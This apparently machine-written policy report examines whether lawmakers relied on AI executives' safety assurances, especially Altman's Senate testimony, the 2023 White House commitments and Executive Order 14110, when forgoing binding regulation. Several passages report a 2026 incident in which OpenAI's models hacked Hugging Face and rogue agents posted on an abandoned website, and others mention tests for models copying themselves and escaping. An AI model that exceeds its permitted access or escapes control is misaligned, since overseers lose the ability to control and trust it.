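# Policymakers' reliance on AI executives' assurances when forgoing binding regulation

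## What it means for officials to rely on a company's assurance

On September 17, 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on artificial intelligence by recalling a private conversation in his office with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Blumenthal said Altman had "assured me" that safeguards, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and other guardrails would prevent the dangers of the technology (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). By then, Blumenthal wanted enforceable rules.

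Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have told legislators, ministers and presidents that they will develop the technology safely. Over the same period, the United States federal government and the British government chose voluntary arrangements over binding rules for the most capable models, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have imposed some binding rules. It is hard to tell whether officials held back because they believed the executives, and answering that question requires defining a few terms.

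An assurance is a statement by a company's leader to officials that the company does, or will do, something to keep its AI systems safe. A voluntary commitment is a published company pledge that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it, though general law, such as the ban on deceptive trade practices, may still apply. Binding regulation is a statute or rule that a public authority or court can enforce against a company.

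Forbearance is an official's decision to forgo or delay binding regulation when it was an option. Reliance is forbearance based at least partly on believing an assurance. An official who holds back because of a general dislike of regulation is forbearing but not relying on anyone. An official who hears an assurance and pushes for a law anyway has not relied on it either. That is roughly Blumenthal's position. By the 2024 hearing, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had drafted a framework with licenses for high-risk AI development and an independent oversight body, but Congress had not enacted it. A legislature's inaction is harder to interpret than a governor's veto because hundreds of members have their own reasons and most never state them.

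### Why officials depend on the companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and very few organizations can build one. In May 2023, GeekWire reported, Altman urged senators to focus their oversight on the small number of companies able to train and deploy such systems. Two months later, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the seven included most of the actors with the expertise and computing power to work at the frontier. This concentration makes a voluntary deal practicable, because a few signatures cover most of the field, but it also leaves officials with hardly anyone else to ask.

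AI companies hold their models and test results, and outsiders see only what the companies release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman before the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023, complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the company had used to train GPT-4, then its newest model (official record, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, and they had no government tests to compare with his account. Britain did not found its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, until that November.

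Most of the experts work for the companies too. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he doubted that Congress could respond quickly and "with enough expertise". When senators did hear a different account, it came from former employees. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the 2024 hearing that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models.

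AI companies know less about their own models than officials might suppose. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, pointed out in 2023 that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. An executive can therefore give officials a false assurance in good faith.

Officials still relied on companies' own accounts in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, investigated. In a letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of their audit and supplied data on only one week of the operation. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal treated the reported restrictions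 as unconfirmed and asked OpenAI whether it had withheld anything from the auditors, so he was relying on the company to describe the gaps in its own disclosure.

### The channels, and the record each one leaves

Sworn testimony leaves the fullest record. The Senate Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses and prints their testimony. For the May 2023 hearing, it also printed prepared statements, written questions from four senators to Altman, and his written answers. Altman also posted his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), on OpenAI's website, so its wording can be checked in two places.

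An oath gives officials more protection against false statements of fact than against broken promises. A witness who knowingly lies about what the company does today risks prosecution, but one who sincerely describes a plan and later drops it does not. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* includes Altman's 2023 statement to senators that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. If OpenAI had changed its plans in the fourth month, his statement would still have been true when he made it. Companies can also decline invitations to testify. Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to attend or send a representative to a September 2025 hearing on the harm that chatbots do to children. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), none of the invited companies appeared.

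Private meetings leave almost no public record. Axios (2023) reported that about 60 lawmakers dined with Altman on the evening before his 2023 testimony and questioned him for more than two hours. Only a few remarks to the press survive, such as Representative Anna Eshoo's that he was "so forthcoming". Altman met senators again in July 2026, after the Hugging Face disclosure. In the Reuters report that CNA published as *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent with US senators*, the names of those he met came from the senators' spokespeople, and the account of what they discussed came from Altman himself, who said they had talked about the hack "a little bit". An assurance given in such a meeting may surface much later, when one participant recalls it without a date or exact wording, as Blumenthal did.

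Letters are better evidence, since they fix a text and a date. The committee printed one from Stability AI, a developer of image models, in its 2023 record. A legislator can also write to press a company for an answer. Blumenthal's letter of September 2026 put seven numbered questions to OpenAI and gave it fifteen days, so that the record would show either a reply or the lack of one. Lobbying is harder to trace, because American lobbyists must disclose their clients and the bills they work on, but not what they told an official. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, telling the 2024 hearing that chief executives call for regulation while tech lobbyists try to kill or hobble every AI bill. If he is right, the public record includes the executives' calls for regulation but omits most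 of the work against the bills.

A signed public pledge has exact wording and named signatories, but it usually includes no way to show that the signatories have kept it. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies committed to internal and external security testing before release, and Fist wanted ways for them to prove that they had done it adequately. He also noted that the commitments on particular systems applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. Companies can also choose when to make a pledge. CBS News reported that OpenAI announced new safeguards for teenagers hours before the 2025 chatbot hearing.

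### "We already do this", "we will do this", "please regulate us"

Executives make three kinds of statements to officials about safety, often in one speech. They describe what the company already does, promise what it will do, and ask to be regulated. Only the first two are assurances, because they are about the company's own conduct, while the third asks the official to act.

In his opening statement to the Senate in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI's charter committed it to maximizing the safety of AI systems. He said the company tested every new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts for reviews and independent audits. He also suggested that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability. Durbin seized on this suggestion, saying he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead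 with us to regulate them".

An inspector with access could quickly check a claim about a company's present practice. A promise can only be checked later, and only if it is specific enough to tell whether the company kept it. Officials who ask for a promise do not always get one. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent, he instead described the current status of Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator, saying it was a research release and not a product.

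A company that asks for regulation has not promised to keep supporting it, so it can change its position without breaking a promise. In 2023 Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should license powerful AI tools and be able to take the license away. Two years later he told senators that requiring prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In July 2026 he told reporters that he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). That September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules with testing standards and independent assessments, according to the Reuters account in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A senator who had taken the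 2023 request as a promise might well feel misled.

Executives who ask for regulation also differ in how much they want. At the same 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, then told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. Blumenthal later complained that the big technology companies always favor regulation, "just not that regulation".

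An executive who asks for rules can seem to have nothing to hide, so officials may more readily believe his account of his company's safeguards. VentureBeat contrasted Altman's reception in 2023 with Zuckerberg's earlier grillings, and noted that Blumenthal praised Altman as an executive who "cares deeply and intensely". Yet taken literally, Altman's request was an argument against forgoing regulation, because he told the senators that government intervention would be critical whatever OpenAI did on its own.

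Altman combined the three again in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, had called for slower development. Altman wrote that OpenAI now made explicit safety assessments before training runs that it expected to raise capabilities significantly, and that companies need not wait for legislation to start giving the public reasons for trust. He also backed a federal framework of safety requirements, as Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reported.

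### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each episode since 2023:

1. What did the executive say, and through which channel?
2. What did the official decide?
3. What shows that the statement influenced the decision?
4. Did the company keep its promise?
5. What did legislators do next?

Influence is the hardest of these to establish. The best evidence is an official who cites the company's assurance as a reason for holding back, preferably at the time of the decision. A decision not to legislate that follows a meeting with a company proves little by itself, because the official may have decided beforehand. Officials usually have other motives too. The Senate hearing of May 2025 was about winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, and Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that the executives urged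 a hands-off approach. A senator who opposed new rules after the hearing might have been thinking about competition with China and not about any company's safeguards.

Whether a company kept its promise depends heavily on the wording. A company plainly breaks a pledge of outside testing before release if it skips the testing, but the 2023 pledge to prioritize research on societal risks is much harder to break. Letters, hearings and bills show what legislators did next. After the Hugging Face breach, Blumenthal used his letter to argue for mandatory independent audits under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions and complained that it had "redacted many important details". Such anger is evidence that legislators think a company fell short, but it is weaker evidence that they had relied on the company before.

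### Timeline, March 2023 to September 2026

- March 29, 2023: The British government publishes a white paper that leaves AI to existing regulators.
- May 16, 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and supports licensing.
- July 21, 2023: Seven AI companies give voluntary commitments at the White House.
- November 1–2, 2023: Britain hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
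- September 17, 2024: Former insiders of OpenAI, Google and Meta testify to the Senate.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- May 8, 2025: Altman returns to the Senate and opposes prior government approval of models.
- September 16, 2025: Parents testify to the Senate about chatbots and their children.
- July 21, 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face.
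- July 29, 2026: Altman meets senators, and President Trump says he is "looking at controls".
- September 3, 2026: OpenAI launches a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra.
- September 9, 2026: Blumenthal and Hawley write separately to Altman about the breach.
- September 14, 2026: Altman backs Amodei's call for a slower pace.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord.

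## Senate testimony and closed meetings in 2023

Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, is one of the best-documented cases of an AI executive reassuring American legislators. Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and Hawley was the senior Republican. Altman's sworn testimony and written statement differ on some points.

### What Altman told the subcommittee

Altman's main assurance was that OpenAI tests its models and has outsiders review them before every release. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that outside experts carry out "detailed reviews and independent audits", and that the months of work on GPT-4 included external red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. He added that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability.

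Altman claimed less in his written statement than in his spoken one. In the corresponding written sentence, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, he described outside experts as providing "feedback" and did not mention audits. A company can ignore feedback, whereas an auditor checks the company against a standard and reports whether it passed. The nearest thing to an audit of GPT-4 elsewhere in the written statement is a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, of the model's ability to carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI was still exploring other ways for outsiders to validate its work. Later in the hearing, Altman named independent audits as one of the rules he would make if he could. A senator who had heard only his opening statement could easily have thought that OpenAI already had the audits he wanted Congress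 to require.

Altman also presented OpenAI's structure as a safeguard. He said a nonprofit governed the company, and he told Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that he held no equity. In his written statement, he added that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, that most directors were independent, and that binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees. Altman was describing the company as it was in May 2023, and he did not promise to keep it that way. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the caps. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors and held about a quarter of its shares.

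Altman weakened one of his reassurances under questioning. When Hawley asked about AI systems that learn to hold people's attention, Altman replied that OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model". He told Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat worried about children, that the company was so short of computer chips that it was better off if people used its products less. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, then asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, and Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

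Altman also asked for rules. When Kennedy pressed for specifics, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licenses. He also proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He suggested to Ossoff that the licensing threshold might depend on computing power or, better, on capabilities such as helping to create novel biological agents.

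But he told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he meant future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, not existing models. The scheme would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. His written statement also allowed for a milder option by proposing "licensing or registration", and a company can usually register by filing information without waiting for approval.

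### How the senators received him

Senators of both parties welcomed the testimony. Durbin summed up the executives' message as "stop me before I innovate again". Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn". Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman said he loved his current job. Graham was impatient with IBM's Montgomery, who did not want a new agency, but told Altman that he was on the right track.

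Private meetings seem to have made senators more willing to trust the executives. Booker said he knew Altman's values from their conversations and found them compelling. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do", and he hoped that other companies would do the same. Even Marcus, who had told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", vouched for the sincerity of Altman, who was sitting next to him.

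An executive can be sincere even if his company's testing is poor, but nobody at the hearing asked who had audited GPT-4 or what the auditors had found. Senator Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came closest when he asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman answered that a model must meet "a bar of safety", and that the company had been deciding what its standards would be during the same six months it spent working on GPT-4. Coons, short of time, steered him back to a technical question about training.

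The senators were more doubtful about government. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. A senator with doubts like these might hesitate to legislate even if he or she did not trust Altman at all.

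Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that the AI industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress". He wanted the kind of voluntary action that many social media platforms had failed to take. In the same speech, he also wanted Congress to require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Voluntary measures were likely to come first, because companies can act in weeks and Congress rarely does. Altman had already been to the White House on May 4, and in July OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments there.

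At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal praised those commitments but called them "only a start" and "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped the hearing would lead to enforceable laws. Rather than rely on the companies' assurances, he used them to argue for a statute, saying that by agreeing to security testing and transparency, the companies had shown that such goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation.

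### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline of the law they wanted. The text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit the industry's influence.

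The senators wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to sue the company. They also wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies are not protected by Section 230, the provision of communications law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

The joint outline combined the agency Altman had proposed with the lawsuits Hawley had preferred at the May hearing. In June, Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023) had reported that Hawley was circulating five principles of his own on corporate guardrails. The joint outline also went further than Altman, who wanted licenses for future systems. The senators named GPT-4, which he had just described to them as carefully tested, as an example of what their rules would cover.

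Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, supported the plan anyway. Brad Smith, its president, told the subcommittee on September 12 that licensing would be a strong start for frontier models and the riskiest uses, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing. He warned against making licenses so hard to get that only a few large companies could hold them. Hawley pressed him on children's use of Microsoft's chatbot and rejected the idea that consumers should trust private companies to protect them. Smith replied that Microsoft worked every day to earn that trust, but a license should ensure accountability. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less supportive. He wanted the need for a license to depend on how a model is used and worried that the United States might give up its lead.

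Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but he did not. He and Hawley had introduced a narrower bill in June that would remove Section 230 protection where the use or provision of generative AI had caused the harm, as Tech Policy Press summarized it. On December 13, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023).

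### The AI Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

The hearing on the framework took place one day before the first AI Insight Forum, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the majority leader, organized the forums with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer thought the usual committee hearings were too slow for the subject and wanted senators to learn about it together before they wrote any bills.

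About twenty guests came to the first session, on September 13, 2023. They included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Schumer also invited union leaders, civil rights advocates and critics of the industry. The session was closed to the press and the public. More than sixty senators attended, and they had to submit their questions in writing.

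Most of what is known about the discussion comes from people who described it afterwards. Schumer said he had asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that they all raised their hands. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee. The Washington Post reported a sharper exchange, in which Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said his team had got Meta's Llama 2 model to give instructions for making a dangerous biological agent. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online.

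Schumer closed the doors because he thought people would speak more frankly without cameras. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress in private and facing no hard questions. Hawley asked why the Senate would invite the world's biggest monopolists to advise it and then shut the public out. The format also made it harder to hold the companies to their word later. Raising a hand does not commit a chief executive to any particular rule, and without a transcript nobody outside the room can check whether he attached conditions or cited his company's safeguards as a reason to go slowly.

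Schumer held nine forums before the end of 2023. In May 2024, his group of four senators published a roadmap for AI policy that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. On the risks of advanced models, the senators encouraged more work on testing and evaluation methods, but they did not propose a licensing agency or attach a draft law. They left most of the drafting of a bill to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

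Eight months after the first forum, the task was therefore back with the committees. Two committee members had published a licensing plan before the forums began. It is hard to call this reliance, because the senators did not cite any company's assurance as their reason, but the companies could make their case in private while the plan was on hold.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's statements to officials in Europe are better documented. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published in TIME in June 2023, drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They concerned the AI Act, then in preparation, which imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight and record-keeping that lets inspectors trace how a system works.

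In June 2022 OpenAI's representatives told Commission officials they worried the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also described its measures against misuse. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but it gave their makers some duties, such as assessing risks. Other companies had lobbied for the same result, so OpenAI's influence on it is uncertain.

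Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. He complained that the company boasted about its safety measures and asked politicians for regulation, then resisted proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views. In September 2022, it said, it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft at the time. OpenAI added that the draft had since changed substantially and that the company still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

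The papers do not prove that Altman misled the Senate. OpenAI wrote them before ChatGPT existed, and a company can consistently believe that GPT-3 needs no special rules and that a far more capable successor needs a license. His public remarks about Europe were also critical. About a week after the May hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

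Still, the contrast between OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels is uncomfortable for the company. Altman supported strict rules for future models in Washington, where no licensing bill existed, but his company described its own safeguards while arguing for lighter duties in Brussels, where a law was close and would have covered products already on sale. Such arguments can lead officials to forgo a rule. European legislators accepted part of OpenAI's argument at most, and in 2024 they enacted a binding law that covers general-purpose models.

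### Altman's 2025 testimony and the return of the licensing bill

Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. He told the committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", rejecting the central feature of his 2023 proposal. He had told Kennedy in 2023 that a model should have to pass specific tests "before it can be deployed into the world", under an agency with the power to license.

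This was arguably a change of judgment. In 2025 Altman said that some policy was good but could easily go too far, and that he had grown more afraid of this as he learned more about how the world works. He did not claim that self-regulation was enough. When Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked in 2023 what could go wrong with an agency, Altman had already said that it might slow American industry down and let China or someone else move faster. By 2025 Chinese developers had come much closer to the American frontier, which gave him a reason to worry more.

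The problem with this defense is that Altman's argument for licensing had also grown stronger. He had told Hirono that a license would be needed as models approached general intelligence, and the models of 2025 were far more capable than GPT-4. But the politics had changed. The new administration disliked AI regulation, and in March 2025 OpenAI had proposed to it a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with relief from state laws. Altman's testimony reversed his earlier position on licensing. It is impossible to tell from the testimony whether he did so out of conviction or convenience, and it may well have been both.

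Blumenthal and Hawley instead introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for advanced models, with red teaming and outside evaluations. A company could not deploy a model until it had met the program's criteria, and one that released a model without taking part would be fined $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. It gave oversight to an existing department rather than the independent body proposed in 2023, but it required approval before release, which Altman had asked for in 2023 and condemned in May 2025.

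The two senators had more success with a narrower subject. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for their bill to keep companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support, away from minors. Before the vote, members limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a requirement for chatbots to disclose to users every 30 minutes that they are not human, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The Senate had not scheduled a floor vote at the time.

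After the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

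## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

Seven AI companies gave the White House written safety promises on July 21, 2023, seven weeks before Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing plan. In October 2023, President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, while the voluntary promises remained in place.

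### From the May meeting to the announcement

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Biden joined briefly to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House (2023) readout, the group discussed openness with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate and verify the safety of AI systems, and protection against attackers. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and committed to "continue engaging" with the administration.

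That was a small promise. No executive vouches for his company's models in the readout, though officials wrote it and may have left such claims out. Twelve days later, Altman gave the Senate much more detailed assurances.

Little is known about the negotiations that followed. The White House hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request, and consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. By July, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, had joined the original four companies. At least one official, Ben Buchanan, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped write the text, as Sanger reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether officials or the companies chose the looser phrases.

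Anthropic's Amodei, Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection came to the White House for the announcement. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta sent presidents rather than chief executives, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

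### The eight commitments

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarized a three-page document with eight commitments. Some commitments produced evidence that outsiders could check, while others were worded so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
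| 1. Test models internally and externally before release | Partly, if the company publishes results or names its testers | No amount or standard of testing |
| 2. Share information on risks with other companies, governments and researchers | Partly: membership of a forum is public, but most of what members share is not | No minimum content |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Hardly | "Investing in" security covers almost any spending |
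| 4. Help outsiders find and report flaws | Yes, from the published terms of reward programs | No list of flaws that must qualify |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Yes, by examining the products | No definition of a "robust" mark |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Yes | Companies judge which dangerous capabilities they can responsibly disclose |
| 7. Prioritize research on risks to society | Partly, from publications | "Prioritizing" and "empowering" have no threshold |
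| 8. Develop AI to address society's greatest challenges | Only that projects exist | Almost any medical or climate project qualifies |

The commitment that mattered most for safety, testing before release, was only partly verifiable. A company could truthfully report that it had hired outside testers without disclosing how much time the testers had, what they looked for or what they found.

The fact sheet was also broader than the document it summarized. According to the fact sheet, the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". In the document, as Fist had noted, the July promise applied only to models more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Llama 2, which Meta had released three days before the July commitments, was weaker than GPT-4 and so was not covered. For the September signatories, the commitments instead covered any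 model more powerful than the company's own best.

The watermarking commitment had a similar gap. The fact sheet referred to AI-generated "content", but the document covered only audio and visual material, not the text that chatbots produce. An official who read only the fact sheet would have overestimated what the companies had promised.

The signatories presented the commitments as temporary, saying they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

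### Whether the administration was holding back

Some observers feared that the commitments, meant as a stopgap before legislation, would delay it. Axios noted on the day of the announcement that they fell well short of several bills then before Congress and could become a rationale for moving slowly on tougher legislation. The White House could not say when the companies would report on their progress or when outsiders would check it. The commitments did not cover privacy rights, disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work or job losses.

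O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told them that history suggested many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. He was thinking of social media, which the Obama administration had treated gently a decade earlier.

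Officials denied that the commitments were a substitute for law. In the fact sheet, the White House said that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. One official told reporters that the commitments did not remove the need for a law and that the administration was in touch with Congress about it. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, promised "waves of action". She also admitted to Axios that the White House had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, and called this "a bad place to be in". She was not simply trusting the companies, but without a way to assess safety, the White House could not judge whether the promised testing worked.

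The administration could have pursued binding rules by sending Congress a bill or by using powers that Congress had already granted. It never published a bill for frontier models, but it used its existing powers in an executive order that October. Officials had said in July that an order was coming, and it followed only three months later, so it would be a stretch to say that the July agreement meant forgoing binding rules on the matters the order covered.

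On testing, however, the Biden administration settled for a promise. No federal rule during its term required a company to test a frontier model to any standard before releasing it, although it is unclear whether the president could have imposed such a rule without Congress.

It is harder to say whether the commitments caused Congress to hold back. Schumer said he would build on them with legislation, and Blumenthal used them to argue for a statute. Congress had already failed for years to regulate technology companies, so its later inaction can be explained without the commitments.

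### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order was long and covered subjects from hiring to health care, but the part that bound AI developers was short. It gave the Commerce Department ninety days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.

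Companies had to report:

- their plans and activities in training such models, including how they protected the training from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Blumenthal and Hawley later chose for their bill. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

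The legal basis for requiring information from AI developers was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. A company officer who willfully refuses such a demand commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using these powers on AI developers. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Some Republicans and business groups argued that Congress had never meant the statute for this purpose.

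The order therefore put legal force behind parts of the first and third commitments. Companies that had promised to test their models and guard their weights now had to give the government their test results and explain how they protected the weights. But the order did not specify which tests to run or give any official the power to block a release after a bad result.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told agencies to review the actions they had taken under it and undo any that conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI. The reporting duty ended with the order, but the Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could restore the duty by executive order.

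After the revocation, no general federal rule required frontier developers to tell the government about their safety tests. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could still act under ordinary law against a company that falsely claimed to test its models, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that affected their choices. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit created under the order, access to their models for testing. The institute survived under a new name but became what Sanger called "a bit player".

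The signatories never withdrew the 2023 commitments, and Trump did not cancel them. From January 2025, federal safeguards for frontier models consisted mostly of companies' voluntary commitments.

### What the signatories could show by the end of 2024

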